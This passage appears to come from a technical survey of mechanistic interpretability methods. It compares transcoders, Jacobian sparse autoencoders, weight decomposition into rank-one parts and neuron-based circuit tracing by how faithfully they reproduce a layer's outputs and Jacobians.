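No published language-model transcoder seems to use Olah's penalty, though he mentions that colleagues were working on how these ideas relate to real models. Related work either measures the Jacobian without training on it or measures only output values. Lindsey and colleagues trained their mixtures of linear transforms to match outputs and compared Jacobians afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians for existing transcoders.

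*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to study how a reasoning model differs from the model it came from. Its measure of "internal faithfulness" compares only values: the vectors inside the two networks, and the predictions after researchers swap some of the layers. The adapted models stay coherent over thousands of tokens, and their answers are about as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on one mathematics benchmark to 13,000 on another. This is a demanding test of behaviour, but it doesn't show how the adapters respond to changes in their inputs.

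We therefore don't know whether Jacobian training would make language-model transcoders more faithful, or how much it would worsen their sparsity and reconstruction error. A good trial would need measures other than Jacobian alignment, since training on the Jacobian could raise alignment through gradient masking. The trial could use the sparse language model of Korznikov and colleagues, where the correct features are known. If the penalty works, the transcoder's vectors should become more similar to the layer's neurons.

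### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A method with a similar name has a different aim. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs. They then look at the function $f_s$ that takes the active features of the first SAE, reconstructs the layer's input from them, runs the original layer, and encodes the result as features of the second SAE. The loss is

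$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|J_{f_s,i,j}\right|$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the SAEs' reconstructions of the layer's input $x$ and output $y$, and $k$ is the number of active features in each SAE. The last term pushes entries of the Jacobian towards zero, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The loss doesn't compare this Jacobian with another one. By the chain rule, it is the layer's own Jacobian at the reconstructed input, expressed in terms of the two sets of features.

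The connections between features therefore come from the real layer, whereas a transcoder's connections come from a separately trained substitute. The SAEs can still distort our view of what the layer computes, because they reconstruct the input imperfectly and determine which features we see.

With 32,000 features in each SAE, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Only the active features matter, so with $k = 32$ this falls to 1,024. On a small model, training a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Including a Jacobian in the loss can therefore be practical, though Farnik and colleagues derived a special formula for MLP layers to compute it quickly.

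Compared with ordinary SAEs, the method made the Jacobian much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse. The function $f_s$ was also close to linear, so its derivatives are a reasonable guide to the effects of larger changes. When Farnik and colleagues applied the method to a model with random weights, the Jacobian was much less sparse than in the trained model, which suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect something the model learned. They consider a direct numerical comparison with transcoders impossible for now, because a transcoder shows what kinds of computation a layer performs, while their method shows which input features a given output feature depends on.

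### Keeping the model's own weights

Another way to avoid a mismatch is to divide the original network into parts instead of training a substitute. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the company Goodfire, do this with a model's weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the other parts leave out, so the parts always sum to exactly $W$. With all the parts in place, the network is the original one, with the same outputs and the same Jacobian at every input, so there is no need to match the Jacobian.

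However, the complete set of parts is no easier to understand than the original, so the method is useful only if a few parts are enough to explain the network's behaviour on each input. A second network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on every token. Training multiplies the part by a number between $g$ and 1, and the model's predictions have to stay the same.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together would be too easy a test, because their effects could cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both parts matter. Training therefore uses many combinations of removals, including the most damaging ones the search finds.

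Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Using all the parts except the remainders gave a loss of 2.72. Using only the parts with an importance above zero gave 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training, so this subset reproduces much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it.

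The subsets were also vulnerable to a search for harmful combinations. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but this leaves open how much robustness to require.

They also compared the parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With each method's usual training, their decomposition increased the prediction loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units did. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the decomposition still performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

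Even a subset that gives the right output can have the wrong derivatives. Suppose a layer copies its two inputs, $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, and we divide it into one part for each. At the input $(3, 0)$ the second part contributes nothing, so we can remove it without changing the output. But the remaining part doesn't respond to $x_2$, while the original layer does. The full method can handle this, because the second part should become important as soon as $x_2$ is no longer zero. But a researcher who used the subset from $(3, 0)$ to predict the effect of raising $x_2$ would get the wrong answer.

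Dividing the network into neurons is simpler and requires no training. Arora and colleagues, who trace circuits this way, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. The full set of neurons again reproduces the original's values and derivatives exactly, and Shabalin and Piotrowski note that attribution graphs with every neuron have a replacement score of 1. But at 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders scored higher than neurons did, so leaving out most of the neurons also lowers the score.

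With either kind of part, researchers can test a subset by removing everything else from the original network and then changing the input. If the smaller network responds as the full one does, the removed parts weren't needed for the response to that change. Because the units of the explanation are already parts of the model, researchers don't have to guess which part each unit corresponds to.
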